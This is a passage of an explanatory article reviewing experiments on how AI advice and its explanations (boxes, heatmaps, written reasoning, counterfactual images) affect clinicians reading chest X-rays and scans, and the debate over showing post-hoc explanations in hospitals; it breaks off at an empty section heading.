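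One of the researchers, rather than a real AI, chose the "AI results" and made 12 of the 90 wrong, with eight false alarms and four missed cancers. In every session after the first, the radiologists saw the word "Normal" or "Abnormal" on the film and heard the experimenter read it aloud. The researchers told them in two sessions that the AI result would stay in the patient's file, and in one that it would be deleted. In the last session, a box marked the suspicious area whenever the AI result was "Abnormal".

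All six radiologists are among the paper's authors, but they read the films under a cover story meant to hide the study's purpose. One saw through it, so the researchers excluded that radiologist's readings. The table shows how often the other five were wrong on the 12 films with wrong AI results.

| | False positives (8 films) | False negatives (4 films) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 51.4% | 2.7% |
| AI result kept on file, no box | 86.0% | 33.0% |
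| AI result deleted, no box | 80.5% | 26.7% |
| AI result kept on file, with box | 80.5% | 20.7% |

Wrong AI results misled the radiologists in both directions. Without AI they missed almost none of the four cancers, but when the AI wrongly reported "Normal" they missed between a fifth and a third. The AI's false alarms raised an already high error rate by about 30 percentage points. Older software also misled readers. Bernstein and colleagues describe a 2004 experiment by Alberdi and colleagues on mammograms where computer-aided detection had missed the cancer. Readers who saw the computer's output called 21% of these cases cancer, compared with 46% for readers who did not see it.

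The evidence that the box helped is weak. On the healthy films, the false-positive rate was 80.5% with the box and 86.0% without it, a difference that could well be chance (p = 0.19). Five radiologists read eight films each, so 5.5 points is about two readings out of 40. Bernstein and colleagues nevertheless list fewer false positives among the benefits of the box.

The fall in missed cancers, from 33.0% to 20.7%, was statistically significant (p = 0.04), but the boxes can't have caused it by marking the cancers. The program drew boxes only on films that it called abnormal, so the four films with a false "Normal" had no box in any session. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes on the other films saved effort, which left the radiologists with more attention for the films without them. Practice could also have produced the improvement, because the session with boxes always came last,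 when the radiologists were reading the same films for the fourth time.

Bernstein and colleagues also argue that the harm would be greater in practice, because they had to falsify the AI's result on films that radiologists were likely to get right, where readers should be hardest to mislead. The four films with cancer fit this description, but the eight healthy films don't, since the radiologists recommended a CT scan on half of them without any AI. The radiologists may have been quick to ask for a scan because the researchers had told them that all the patients were smokers aged 55 to 75, and a false alarm may be especially persuasive to a reader who is already undecided.

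### When accuracy means agreement

Some of the most favourable evidence for marking X-rays comes from an experiment that included no wrong advice. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 223 physicians in the United States and Canada, 106 of them radiologists and 117 in internal or emergency medicine. Each physician reviewed eight patient cases, which included a short history, a chest X-ray and a proposed diagnosis. On half of the X-rays, arrows pointed at the area behind the diagnosis. A radiologist on the team wrote all of the advice and placed the arrows, but the researchers told about half of the physicians that the advice came from an AI system and the rest that it came from an experienced radiologist.

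With arrows, the internal and emergency physicians were right 5.7 percentage points more often (p = 0.042). The radiologists gained 3.4 points, which was not significant (p = 0.12), perhaps because they had little room to improve. When the advice had arrows and was labelled as AI, the radiologists were right 94.6% of the time and the other physicians 86.8%. Physicians also did somewhat better when they believed the advice came from an AI. For advice labelled as human, arrows multiplied the odds of a right answer by 2.3. For advice labelled as AI, the fitted model implies a factor of only about 1.3, although the difference could be due to chance.

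Since all the advice was right, the researchers counted an answer as accurate if the physician agreed with the advice. The 5.7-point gain in accuracy was therefore also a 5.7-point gain in agreement. Physicians may have looked where the arrow pointed and agreed because they found disease there, in which case an arrow on healthy lung would make them disagree. Or the arrow may have made the advice more convincing in general, in which case it would make false positives more convincing too. The researchers would have had to include wrong advice to distinguish between these possibilities.

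In an earlier experiment, published in 2021, Gaube and colleagues gave physicians advice on the same cases without arrows, and some of the advice was wrong. The physicians often failed to reject the wrong advice. Radiologists rated advice lower when they thought it came from an AI, yet they followed it as often as advice they thought came from a human.

The researchers suspect that the physicians in the second study would also have accepted wrong advice. Their reason is that both groups did about equally well on correct advice without arrows (p = 0.09 for the difference). This is a weak argument, because two groups can agree with correct advice equally often and still respond differently to wrong advice.

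### Boxes on false pneumonia

RSNA's *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024) summarizes a later experiment, led by Drew Prinster and Amama Mahmood at Johns Hopkins University, that paired drawn explanations with advice that was sometimes wrong. The participants were 132 radiologists and 88 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Each read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI assistant, which was right on six and wrong on two. One group saw a box around the area that supposedly led to the diagnosis, and the other saw a similar X-ray from an earlier patient with that diagnosis. Radiologists on the research team made both kinds of explanation by hand, and neither group received advice without an explanation.

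| | Accuracy with a box | Accuracy with a similar film |
|---|---|---|
| Advice right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Advice wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

The researchers varied at random which films came with wrong advice, so the fall from 92.8% to 23.6% was clearly due to the advice and not to harder films. But no one read the films without advice, so the experiment can't show how much of the fall came from right advice helping and how much from wrong advice doing harm.

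In four of the eight cases, the wrong advice was pneumonia, so these cases are the closest test of a false pneumonia flag. One of the films was normal, two showed a pneumothorax and one showed pulmonary oedema. Physicians gave the right diagnosis in 21 of 97 readings (22%) when they saw a box around the supposed pneumonia, and in 32 of 128 (25%) when they saw a similar film. On the normal film, 6 of the 28 physicians who saw a box correctly called it normal, compared with 11 of the 28 who saw a similar film, but there were too few readings for this difference to prove much.

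The difference between the two kinds of explanation was significant when the advice was right but not when it was wrong (p = 0.39). If these results are taken at face value, boxes would give better results unless about three quarters of the advice was wrong. In the earlier example of a classifier used where 5% of patients have pneumonia, 70% of the flags were false, which is close to that limit.

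The claim that boxes encourage overreliance rests mainly on another measure, which the researchers call simple trust. It rises when a physician agrees with the advice quickly. With boxes, simple trust was higher and physicians spent about four seconds less considering the advice, whether the advice was right or wrong. Paul Yi, one of the study's senior authors, concluded that boxes made physicians trust the AI more quickly regardless of its accuracy. That concern is reasonable, but a box is also faster to take in than a second radiograph, so some of the speed may reflect less reading rather than more trust.

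### Films that were hard anyway

Clinicians can score low on films with wrong AI advice even when the advice did no harm. In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024) tested 69 physicians, 25 of them radiologists, with predictions and heatmaps from a real network. Each physician diagnosed 12 films from the NIH collection by choosing from 14 options. The findings were masses or nodules, enlarged hearts, pneumothorax and effusion, but not pneumonia. Three films came without AI, three with a prediction alone, three with a prediction and an optional heatmap, and three with a prediction and four similar films.

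| | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 45% | 24% |
| Prediction alone | 64% | 27% |
| Prediction and heatmap | 65% | 25% |
| Prediction and similar films | 69% | 27% |

Physicians who saw a wrong prediction were right only about a quarter of the time, but those who saw no prediction (first row) did no better on the same films. The network had failed on films that people also find difficult, so few physicians would have been right even without the wrong advice. Without the first row, the low accuracy would look like severe overreliance on the AI.

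Solomon and colleagues acknowledge that difficulty may explain the pattern. They also suggest that clinicians rely on their own expertise when the AI is wrong and that clinicians trust the AI too much, two conclusions that are hard to reconcile. Their results can't establish either one, because that would require comparing each physician's answer with what the same physician would have said without the prediction.

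The heatmap made almost no difference in either column. But each physician read only about one film with a wrong prediction and a heatmap, so the 95% confidence interval for that group is wide, from 11% to 39%, and an effect of ten points in either direction could have gone unnoticed. Physicians could also choose whether to open the heatmap. This is realistic, but if many left it closed, we can learn little from the row about how heatmaps affect those who look at them.

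A network's real errors probably include both films that would also mislead a doctor, such as pulmonary oedema that resembles pneumonia, and films that mislead only the network, such as a healthy film with an unusual hospital marker. Bad advice can turn a doctor's correct diagnosis into a wrong one only if she would have been right without it, so an experiment that pairs easy films with false AI results will find more harm than one that uses a network's actual mistakes.

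### A study with fewer false alarms

One experiment found a clear benefit from heatmaps. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays with the help of an AI. Some saw only its prediction, and others also saw a heatmap. Average balanced accuracy (the mean of sensitivity and specificity) was 79.1% with the prediction alone and 83.8% with the heatmap (p = 0.010).

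Both groups had the same average disease detection rate, 90.4%. If this rate is the sensitivity, the two figures determine the specificity:

specificity = 2 × balanced accuracy − sensitivity

This gives about 68% with the prediction alone and 77% with the heatmap. The whole benefit would then be fewer false positives, with radiologists reporting a lesion on about 23 of every 100 healthy films instead of 32. Developers hope heatmaps will bring this improvement, and it is large enough to matter to patients.

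This doesn't necessarily mean that the heatmaps helped radiologists catch the AI's false alarms, because specificity covers every healthy film, including those the AI correctly called healthy. A radiologist who sees a faint shadow on such a film might order a scan when the AI gives only a score, but accept the AI's answer when a heatmap shows that the AI found nothing there. Her false positives would then fall even if she accepted every false alarm as before. Separate results for the AI's right and wrong predictions would show whether the heatmaps helped her catch its false alarms.

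When the AI's advice was wrong, accuracy with a picture was 2.2 points higher than without one in Jabbour's survey, about two points lower in the experiment by Solomon and colleagues, and 5.5 points higher on the healthy films in the study by Bernstein and colleagues. None of these differences differs reliably from zero. In the two experiments where wrong advice lowered accuracy, clinicians who saw a picture were still much less accurate than those who worked without AI.

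### Why clinicians follow wrong advice

Researchers have proposed several reasons, and the experiments test some of them better than others.

Anchoring means that an early piece of information pulls later judgements towards it. A doctor who reads "pneumonia" before she has studied the film may interpret what she sees in that light. Looking at the film first may not prevent this. The physicians in the Prinster and Mahmood experiment opened each film before they saw the advice, and most of them still ended up with the wrong diagnosis when the advice was wrong. But they didn't have to write down a diagnosis before seeing the advice, and people may find it easier to drop an impression than an answer they have recorded. In the 2026 study *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, doctors have to answer from the film alone before they see the AI's annotation. They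 then say whether they would order a CT scan, so the researchers can count how many decisions the annotation changes.

A picture may also guide the search by drawing the eye to one area. A doctor who expects pneumonia may find something pale enough to fit there and spend less time on the rest of the film. Consistent with this, Bernstein and colleagues found that boxes helped radiologists detect more of the cancers that the AI had correctly reported. But guided search can't fully explain the errors in Jabbour's survey. Clinicians' accuracy fell by 11.3 points when they saw biased predictions without a picture, and colours over the bones gave them no reason to see disease in the lungs. None of these experiments recorded eye movements, which would test the explanation directly.

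A doctor who already suspects pneumonia may also take a coloured patch as confirmation and stop looking for other causes. If so, false flags should be most persuasive when the film resembles pneumonia. The Prinster and Mahmood data slightly support this. Physicians given false pneumonia advice correctly diagnosed the film with pulmonary oedema in 10 of 54 readings and the normal film in 17 of 56. But there was only one film of each kind, so any other difference between the two could explain the gap. The form of the explanation may matter as well, since *Fool Me Once* (2024) found that written explanations increased overreliance and that adding heatmaps reduced it.

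Jabbour stresses clinicians' limited knowledge of AI as the explanation. A clinician has to know what a heatmap represents before she can see that one is wrong. This explanation is plausible because two thirds of participants did not know about systematic bias, but the survey did not train anyone, so it can't show that training would help. Gaube and colleagues found that physicians who claimed more knowledge of AI were more often right. But being right in that experiment meant agreeing with the AI, so the finding may only show that physicians who are comfortable with AI follow it more readily.

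Fear of being on record as disagreeing with the AI was the only motive that any of these researchers deliberately varied. When Bernstein and colleagues told radiologists that the AI result would be deleted, the false positive rate fell from 86.0% to 80.5% (p = 0.03). This effect makes sense, because a radiologist who ignores a recorded warning may later have to explain why in court. But even with the result deleted, the rate was about 29 percentage points higher than without AI, so most of the AI's influence must come from something else.

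### What an online case leaves out

In all of these experiments, the doctors' decisions affect no patients. This could make participants careless about accepting a false pneumonia diagnosis and exaggerate overreliance. But in an editorial quoted by AuntMinnie, Rohan Khera and colleagues expect the time pressure that many clinicians face to make such errors worse.

Doctors in hospitals also have more ways to catch a mistake, such as comparing the film with an older one, asking a colleague, ordering another test or waiting a few hours to see whether the patient develops a fever. The clinicians in Jabbour's study had symptoms and laboratory results, which should have helped them reject a false pneumonia diagnosis, but they still lost accuracy. The physicians in the study by Solomon and colleagues had only a still image on a website.

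The explanations in several of the experiments were also unlike the output of a pneumonia classifier. In the Prinster and Mahmood experiment, radiologists drew each box to suit the diagnosis, and drew it more tightly when the simulated AI reported high confidence. Grad-CAM maps are vaguer and often miss the finding, as the comparison with radiologists' outlines showed. A badly placed heatmap might persuade fewer doctors than a neat box, or it might make them distrust the AI's correct flags too. Jabbour's biased heatmaps were also artificial, but because they were so plainly wrong. Neither experiment tested the ordinary false positive, in which a blurry patch covers a part of the lung where pneumonia could be.

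How often the AI is wrong may matter just as much. Its advice was wrong in 13% of cases in the experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, a quarter in the Prinster and Mahmood experiment, a third in the experiment by Solomon and colleagues, and half of the cases with AI in Jabbour's survey. The physicians in the Prinster and Mahmood experiment had been told that the assistant performed about as well as an expert, and with only eight films they had little chance to find out otherwise. A doctor who uses the same classifier for a year will form her own opinion of it. She may start to dismiss all pneumonia flags, including the true ones, if seven in ten turn out to be false, or stop checking them if false flags are rare.

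## Which explanations help, and which mislead?

An explanation helps a doctor judge a flag only if it tends to look better when the AI is right than when it is wrong.

Bayes' rule shows how much a convincing explanation should change her mind:

odds after = odds before × (share of true flags with a convincing explanation) / (share of false flags with a convincing explanation)

In the earlier example, 30% of flags were right at a prevalence of 5%, so the odds that a flag was true were 3 to 7. Suppose the explanation is convincing for 80% of true flags and 40% of false ones. A convincing explanation then doubles the odds to 6 to 7, a 46% chance that the flag is true. An unconvincing one lowers the chance to 12.5%. But if the explanation is convincing for 80% of both true and false flags, the chance stays at 30%, and a doctor impressed by it will only accept more false flags.

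Chapagai and colleagues found almost no difference in heatmap placement between true and false flags, so placement alone is unlikely to meet this condition. The lung-lesion experiment by Senoner and colleagues, in which heatmaps raised radiologists' accuracy, may be an exception. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) quotes them as finding that experts with explanations were more likely to follow accurate predictions and "more likely to overrule them when they were wrong". The quotation gives no figures, so it doesn't show how many false alarms the heatmaps exposed.

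### Eighty films and four kinds of advice

In *Fool Me Once*, Kayser and colleagues (2024) tested the condition directly by recording both whether the AI was right and how good its explanation was. Their 85 participants ranged from medical students to doctors training in radiology, mostly in the United Kingdom and Romania. The researchers left out specialist radiologists because they expected decision support to help people who can read a chest X-ray but are not experts the most. The results therefore apply better to a junior doctor on a ward than to a specialist radiologist.

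Each participant read 80 chest X-rays in four randomly ordered blocks of 20. One block showed only the AI's suggestion, one added a Grad-CAM heatmap, one added a short text, and one added both. Participants believed that each block used a different AI model, but the same network made all the suggestions.

For each film, the AI named one finding as present: pneumonia, atelectasis, pulmonary oedema, fluid overload from heart failure, aspiration (inhaled food or fluid) or alveolar haemorrhage (bleeding into the air sacs). Participants also saw some patient information, and they rated the finding "not present", "maybe present" or "definitely present". The researchers chose the films so that the AI was right 70% of the time. Because the AI never named a finding as absent, every wrong suggestion was a false positive, and each participant saw about 24 false positives.

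Three experienced radiologists set the reference standard by majority vote. Their agreement was moderate, with kappas between 0.45 and 0.50, even after the researchers removed films that one radiologist rated "definitely present" and another "not present". Some of the false positives are therefore open to dispute.

The network first predicted the finding and then generated text to support it, in a style learned from real radiology reports. The three radiologists scored each explanation from 1 to 7 for how much correct information it contained. When the suggested diagnosis was wrong, they judged how well the explanation picked out signs relevant to that disease. A heatmap over a real pale area could therefore score well for pneumonia even if the patient had heart failure. The score does not measure faithfulness, because the radiologists did not test what the network had used.

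### Convincing, confusing, revealing and misleading

Kayser and colleagues split the explanations at the median score, then split each half by whether the AI was correct. They illustrate each of the four resulting cases with a chest X-ray.

| Case | AI's suggestion | Explanation | Example | Effect on readers in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing | Right | Good | Pneumonia, correctly reported | High accuracy, especially with text |
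| Confusing | Right | Poor | Aspiration, correctly reported | Lower accuracy than with no explanation |
| Revealing | Wrong | Poor | Atelectasis, falsely reported | Higher accuracy than with no explanation |
| Misleading | Wrong | Good | Alveolar haemorrhage, falsely reported | More agreement with the false finding |

In the convincing and revealing cases, the quality of the explanation matches the correctness of the advice, so a reader who trusts good explanations and doubts poor ones will judge the advice well. In the other two cases, the same habit leads her to the wrong judgment. A false pneumonia flag can easily be a misleading case when the explanation highlights a real pale area on the X-ray.

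Across all X-rays, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. Differences appeared only when the researchers separated correct from incorrect suggestions and good from poor explanations.

The results suggest that text explanations mainly increased agreement with the AI, whether or not it was right. Participants agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time with text and 63.8% on average in the other conditions. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, participants who saw text were 6.2 percentage points less accurate than those who saw heatmaps and 7.3 points less accurate than those who saw both. When the suggestion was wrong but the text was good, they were 10.1 points more likely to accept the false finding than with no explanation. When the suggestion was correct but the explanation was poor, they were 6.6 points more accurate with text than with heatmaps.

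When the suggestion was wrong, heatmaps had an advantage over text explanations, but Kayser and colleagues do not list a significant gain over the suggestion alone. The heatmaps may therefore only have done less harm than the text.

### How often must the explanation match?

Heatmaps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points when explanation quality did not match AI correctness. When the two matched, text and heatmaps together gave the highest accuracy, 6.3 points above no explanation, 4.5 above heatmaps alone and 7.1 above text alone. In the matching cases, heatmaps alone therefore raised accuracy by only 1.8 points over no explanation, and text alone lowered it by 0.8.

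| Change in accuracy compared with no explanation (percentage points) | Quality matches correctness | Quality and correctness diverge |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | +1.8 | −4.9 |
| Text and heatmap | +6.3 | −3.9 |

At face value, a heatmap alone would have to match the AI's correctness about 73% of the time to break even, compared with about 38% for the combination. These estimates are rough because the 3.9-point loss was not quite significant (p = 0.06), and the paper also gives the combination's gain as 4.3 points without making the comparison clear. Using that figure would raise the combination's break-even point to about 48%. The combination's benefit in matching cases remained significant after a correction for the number of tests, but some of the paper's other results did not.

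The films may also explain part of the differences, because each kind of explanation was scored separately and the films with good heatmaps were not always those with good texts. The statistical model allows for some films being harder than others, but it can't remove this problem completely. A hospital would also have to measure the share of matching cases for its own classifier rather than take it from the experiment, because the researchers deliberately chose films with a wide spread of explanation scores.

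Kayser and colleagues think that readers combined clues from the text and heatmap to judge whether the AI was right. For example, a doctor might notice that the text describes the left lung while the heatmap highlights the right. But if the two agree, she may treat them as independent evidence, even though the same network produced both.

People made this mistake in an experiment outside medicine. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with advice from an AI that combined photographs and technical specifications. The advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the two sources agreed, so agreement was no reason to trust it more. Participants still followed the advice more often when they could see that the sources agreed, but seeing disagreement did not change their decisions. Written explanations also made participants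 more likely to accept the advice, whether or not it was right. The explanations improved overall accuracy, as one would expect when the advice is usually right.

### The favourite format

After the 80 films, Kayser and colleagues asked participants to rank the four conditions. Text came first with an average rank of 1.85, followed by the combination (2.05), no explanation (2.98) and heatmaps (3.11). Participants also guessed that the AI with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the AI with text, although the two were equally accurate. A developer who followed these preferences would choose text, which had the worst results on false positives. In Wagner and Schlippe's survey, physicians rated a written report combined with a box best.

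The low opinion of heatmaps may have protected readers, because they were more willing to disagree with an AI whose heatmaps looked wrong. Ratings of individual films support this. When participants correctly rejected a suggestion, they rated less correct heatmaps as more useful. This did not happen with text alone or text combined with heatmaps. A red patch in an implausible place is easier to recognize as a fault than an error in a fluent sentence about a faint opacity, which readers have to check against the film.

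Explanations also slowed participants down. They spent an average of 36.0 seconds on a film with no explanation, 39.6 with a heatmap, 42.8 with text and 43.1 with both. Over 100 films, showing both would add about 12 minutes.

### Step-by-step reasoning for radiologists

Text explanations did much better in an experiment led by researchers at LMU Munich. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 US radiologists, with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience, to type in a diagnosis for each of 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge. Each case had a short description of the patient and one or two CT or MRI images, not chest X-rays.

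The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of advice from a 2024 version of GPT-4, a language model that can process images. The model gave either a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The table's last column shows how often radiologists gave the AI's diagnosis (the first one, for the list) when it was wrong.

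| Advice | GPT-4 correct | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | Wrong diagnosis followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | 75% | +5.0 points | 25% to 31% |
| List of five | 65% (first entry), 80% (any entry) | +2.5 points | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 30% |

The ranges depend on whether the explanation was also wrong. Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was clearly different from zero (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2 points).

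Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five possible diagnoses can create a false impression of completeness, so that radiologists stop looking for a diagnosis that isn't on the list. However, the two groups of radiologists did not face the same errors, because the list's first entry was wrong in seven cases and the step-by-step diagnosis in only four. Some of the difference between the groups may also come from how tempting those errors were.

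The researchers conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians recognize the AI's mistakes. Their data support this in comparison with the list, but radiologists who saw only a diagnosis followed wrong advice about as rarely as those who saw the reasoning. LMU München's press release, *Medizinische Diagnosen*, warns that brief answers can also encourage misplaced trust, but these figures don't show that. With reasoning rather than a diagnosis alone, GPT-4 was right in one more case, and radiologists were more willing to accept a correct diagnosis when its explanation contained errors (94.0% compared with 81.2%).

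Spitzer and colleagues tried two ways to separate the effect of the format from that of GPT-4's accuracy. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage in a statistical model that adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct. But when they kept only the cases in which GPT-4's correctness was the same in all three formats, the reasoning had no significant effect. Accuracy in those cases was 94.0% with reasoning, 95.8% with the list, 89.6% with the diagnosis alone and 77.6% without AI. These percentages are consistent with only eight cases, and with accuracy this high, GPT-4 was probably right in nearly all of them, so they provide little evidence about how radiologists handle its errors.

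GPT-4 alone was also more accurate than any group of radiologists. Under those conditions, an explanation format can improve accuracy just by leading readers to agree with the model more often.

### Why text helped in one experiment and misled in the other

The 12.2-point gain is the difference between radiologists who had AI advice and radiologists who had none. Kayser and colleagues gave everyone AI advice, with or without an explanation, and compared the two. The nearest equivalent in the Munich experiment is the 7.2-point difference between step-by-step reasoning and the diagnosis alone, and part of that difference comes from GPT-4's better answers.

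The tasks also differed in how much readers could benefit. A radiologist who has to name a disease without a list of options may not think of the right one, so a correct suggestion can help a great deal. Participants in the study by Kayser and colleagues only had to accept or reject a named finding, which is much the same choice a doctor faces when a classifier flags pneumonia.

The step-by-step explanations averaged 189 words and, according to LMU München, set out image features, clinical clues and reasons for excluding other diagnoses. A radiologist can check each of these against the scan and the patient's history. The short texts in the other study instead justified a finding that the network had already chosen. GPT-4's step-by-step answers also never combined a wrong diagnosis with a correct explanation. That combination is the one most like the misleading case in which text harmed the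 younger doctors and students most.

Experience may also matter. Experienced radiologists are better placed to notice that a scan lacks a described feature than medical students are with a chest X-ray. Neither experiment varied the readers, the task and the text separately, so the results don't show which difference mattered most. The study by Kayser and colleagues is the closer match for a ward doctor deciding whether to believe a pneumonia flag. The Munich results are a reason to test texts with checkable steps on radiologists reading chest X-rays.

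### Clearing the haze from the film

Counterfactual images explain an AI's answer by showing an altered radiograph that would change it, instead of using colours or words. To make these images for pneumonia, Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *GANterfactual*, trained one network to turn normal films into pneumonia films and another to do the reverse. Training penalised the networks for producing unrealistic films, changing films already in the target group, and making changes that the other network could not undo.

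An additional penalty links the images to the classifier. For a film that is meant to change from normal to pneumonia, it is

penalty = (p_normal − 0)² + (p_pneumonia − 1)²

where the two values are the classifier's probabilities for the altered film. If it gives the film a 60% probability of pneumonia, the penalty is 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32. At 95% the penalty is only 0.005. Training therefore favours changes that go well beyond the point where the answer flips. With this penalty, 94.7% of altered test films changed the classifier's answer, compared with 37.8% without it.

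Mertes and colleagues compared these images with LIME and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which traces a score back through the network to the pixels. The 118 participants were lay people recruited online, and only eight had any experience in health care. Each saw one kind of explanation for 12 films, with equal numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. Participants gave their own diagnosis, then predicted the AI's while using a slider to blend the film with its explanation. After each prediction, they learned the AI's diagnosis.

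Participants shown counterfactual images predicted the AI's answers much better than those shown LIME or LRP heatmaps, by about 1.5 standard deviations. They also described its reasoning more accurately. The classifier had learned to separate normal films from films with lung opacity, but people who saw LIME or LRP often said it relied on the spine, heart or abdomen instead of the haze in the lungs. Counterfactual images scored higher on satisfaction than both heatmap methods, but on trust they scored significantly higher than LRP only.

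The advantage in prediction comes partly from the task itself. A counterfactual image always moves the film away from the AI's answer, so if the slider makes the lungs hazier, the AI must have classified the film as normal. Participants could work out this rule from the feedback and apply it without understanding the classifier. The areas highlighted by LIME and LRP did not reveal the answer in this way. The study also did not test the decision doctors face in a hospital, where they already know the AI's answer and have to decide whether it is right.

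Testing with lay people can show whether an explanation conveys a simple fact, in this case that the classifier responds to haze, but not whether it would help a clinician, who already knows that pneumonia looks hazy. A radiologist can also look at the part of the lung a heatmap highlights and judge whether it is diseased, which a lay person can't do. Mertes and colleagues expect that their strongly altered images might look exaggerated to experts.

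In *Explaining the Black-box Smoothly*, Singla, Eslami and colleagues (2021) tested how well 12 radiology residents understood a classifier's decision when shown a different kind of counterfactual chest X-ray, a heatmap, images from a general image-translation network, or no explanation. Only their counterfactual images significantly improved understanding compared with no explanation. They argue that a heatmap shows where the classifier found its evidence but not what it found there, and several diseases can affect the same part of the lung. Understanding a decision is still different from recognizing that it is wrong, and *The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* reports that false positives were still hard to detect with latent shift.

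## Should a hospital show these heatmaps, and what should it test first?

A hospital that installs a pneumonia classifier has to decide whether to show doctors a heatmap with each X-ray it flags. Researchers have argued for years about whether post-hoc explanations belong in medicine. Even strong critics accept that developers can use them to look for faults, so the dispute is mostly about whether doctors should use them when assessing individual patients.

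### The case against

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam made a well-known version of the objection in 2021, which Cinà, Röber and colleagues summarize and then reply to in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (2025). The objection is that explanations can help people understand how a model behaves in general, but users often can't tell whether an explanation makes sense for a single patient, so they fall back on intuition. A doctor who sees colour over a faint haze will naturally assume the network responded to the haze, though it may have responded to a skin fold in the same place. Ghassemi and colleagues would rather rely on thorough validation, which means testing the classifier on many patients.

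In *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, Babic and colleagues (2021) warn regulators against requiring explanations. Many of the AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared by then used models that nobody can interpret directly, so requiring explanations would in practice mean requiring post-hoc ones. The researchers call what users gain from these "ersatz understanding" (quoted in Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*). The doctor feels that she understands the prediction better, but it still comes from the same opaque model.

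Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that a post-hoc explanation can't be completely faithful, because an explanation that matched the model perfectly could replace it. If explanations are right 90% of the time, the user doesn't know which 10% are wrong. This argument fits LIME well, because LIME approximates the classifier with a simpler formula. It fits class activation maps on DenseNet-121 less well, because those maps add up exactly to the classifier's raw score before the bias is added.

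Rudin also objects, as do Singla and colleagues, that even an exact map shows which parts of the image the network used but not how it used them. In her example, the heatmaps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same on one photograph. A hospital can check for this problem by asking the maker for the pneumonia and pulmonary oedema heatmaps of the same films.

Rudin would replace such classifiers with models that people can interpret directly, and she disputes the common belief that these must be less accurate. Her best evidence comes from data with meaningful columns, such as a person's age and number of past crimes. In her work on failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. An X-ray has only pixels, and she acknowledges that interpretability is much harder to define for images. Still, she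 thinks developers can build some forms of it into a neural network without losing accuracy. For example, a classifier could compare parts of an X-ray with typical cases of pneumonia. The doctor could see the comparison, but a neural network would still determine which X-rays count as similar.

In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) propose that instead of relying on explanations, qualified experts should test a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes. Doctors would then rely on the certified result. The researchers compare this to acetaminophen (paracetamol), which doctors have prescribed for decades because trials showed that it works, although nobody fully understands how. They add that explanations tend to be least accurate for cases close to the model's decision boundary, where a doctor would most want one.

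Some of the evidence that critics of heatmaps cite is weaker than they suggest. In Jabbour's survey, clinicians lost accuracy when a biased AI came with heatmaps, but they lost at least as much without the heatmaps. The survey therefore shows that heatmaps did not protect clinicians, not that heatmaps caused the harm.

### The case for

A heatmap can direct a doctor to a place she might otherwise overlook, such as the lung behind the heart. For this purpose it only has to mark the disease, whether or not it is faithful to the classifier. The best evidence that this can work is the lung-lesion experiment, in which radiologists were more accurate with heatmaps than with predictions alone. A hospital that wants to use heatmaps this way should test how often the highlighted area contains disease. A network trained to draw boxes around disease may well do better on that test than Grad-CAM.

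Clinicians also ask for explanations, as most participants did in Wagner and Schlippe's survey. But the same participants rated heatmaps poorly, so a hospital could offer clinicians a written report or a box instead.

Cinà and colleagues offer the fullest reply to the critics. They call the choice between validation and explanation a false dichotomy, since a hospital can insist on both. They also reject the comparison with drugs. They think a complex AI tool is more like a radiography machine, which only trained specialists may operate because its users have to recognize and control its failures. They argue that people who misread explanations need training, just as researchers who misuse p-values do.

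They also doubt that trials alone are enough, because trials are slow and expensive, often include unrepresentative patients and can soon go out of date. This is especially a problem for a pneumonia classifier, because its maker may update it and hospitals differ. That is a reason to test the classifier again at each hospital, but it doesn't show that a heatmap could replace such a test.

Cinà and colleagues concede much of the critics' point about images. A doctor can judge whether a patient's glucose level is a sensible reason for a prediction, but when an explanation highlights an area of an image, she doesn't know whether the model recognized the same thing there as she did. They still think she can weigh the explanation against other findings, such as markers of infection in a blood test. That would help only if heatmaps looked different for true and false positives, and the heatmaps'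 placement hardly differed in the tests by Chapagai and colleagues.

Their more promising argument is that heatmaps can help the hospital as a whole. A doctor who repeatedly sees them highlight pacemakers can report it, and the developer can check whether the model is using pacemakers as a shortcut. The critics would probably agree. *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's report on a talk by Ghassemi, recommends using explanations to audit and monitor AI systems, and Afroogh and colleagues accept that explanation tools are useful for debugging. A hospital could therefore have its quality team examine heatmaps from hundreds of films without showing them to doctors. Whether doctors should also see them depends on how heatmaps change their decisions, which the hospital can measure.

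### What the rules require

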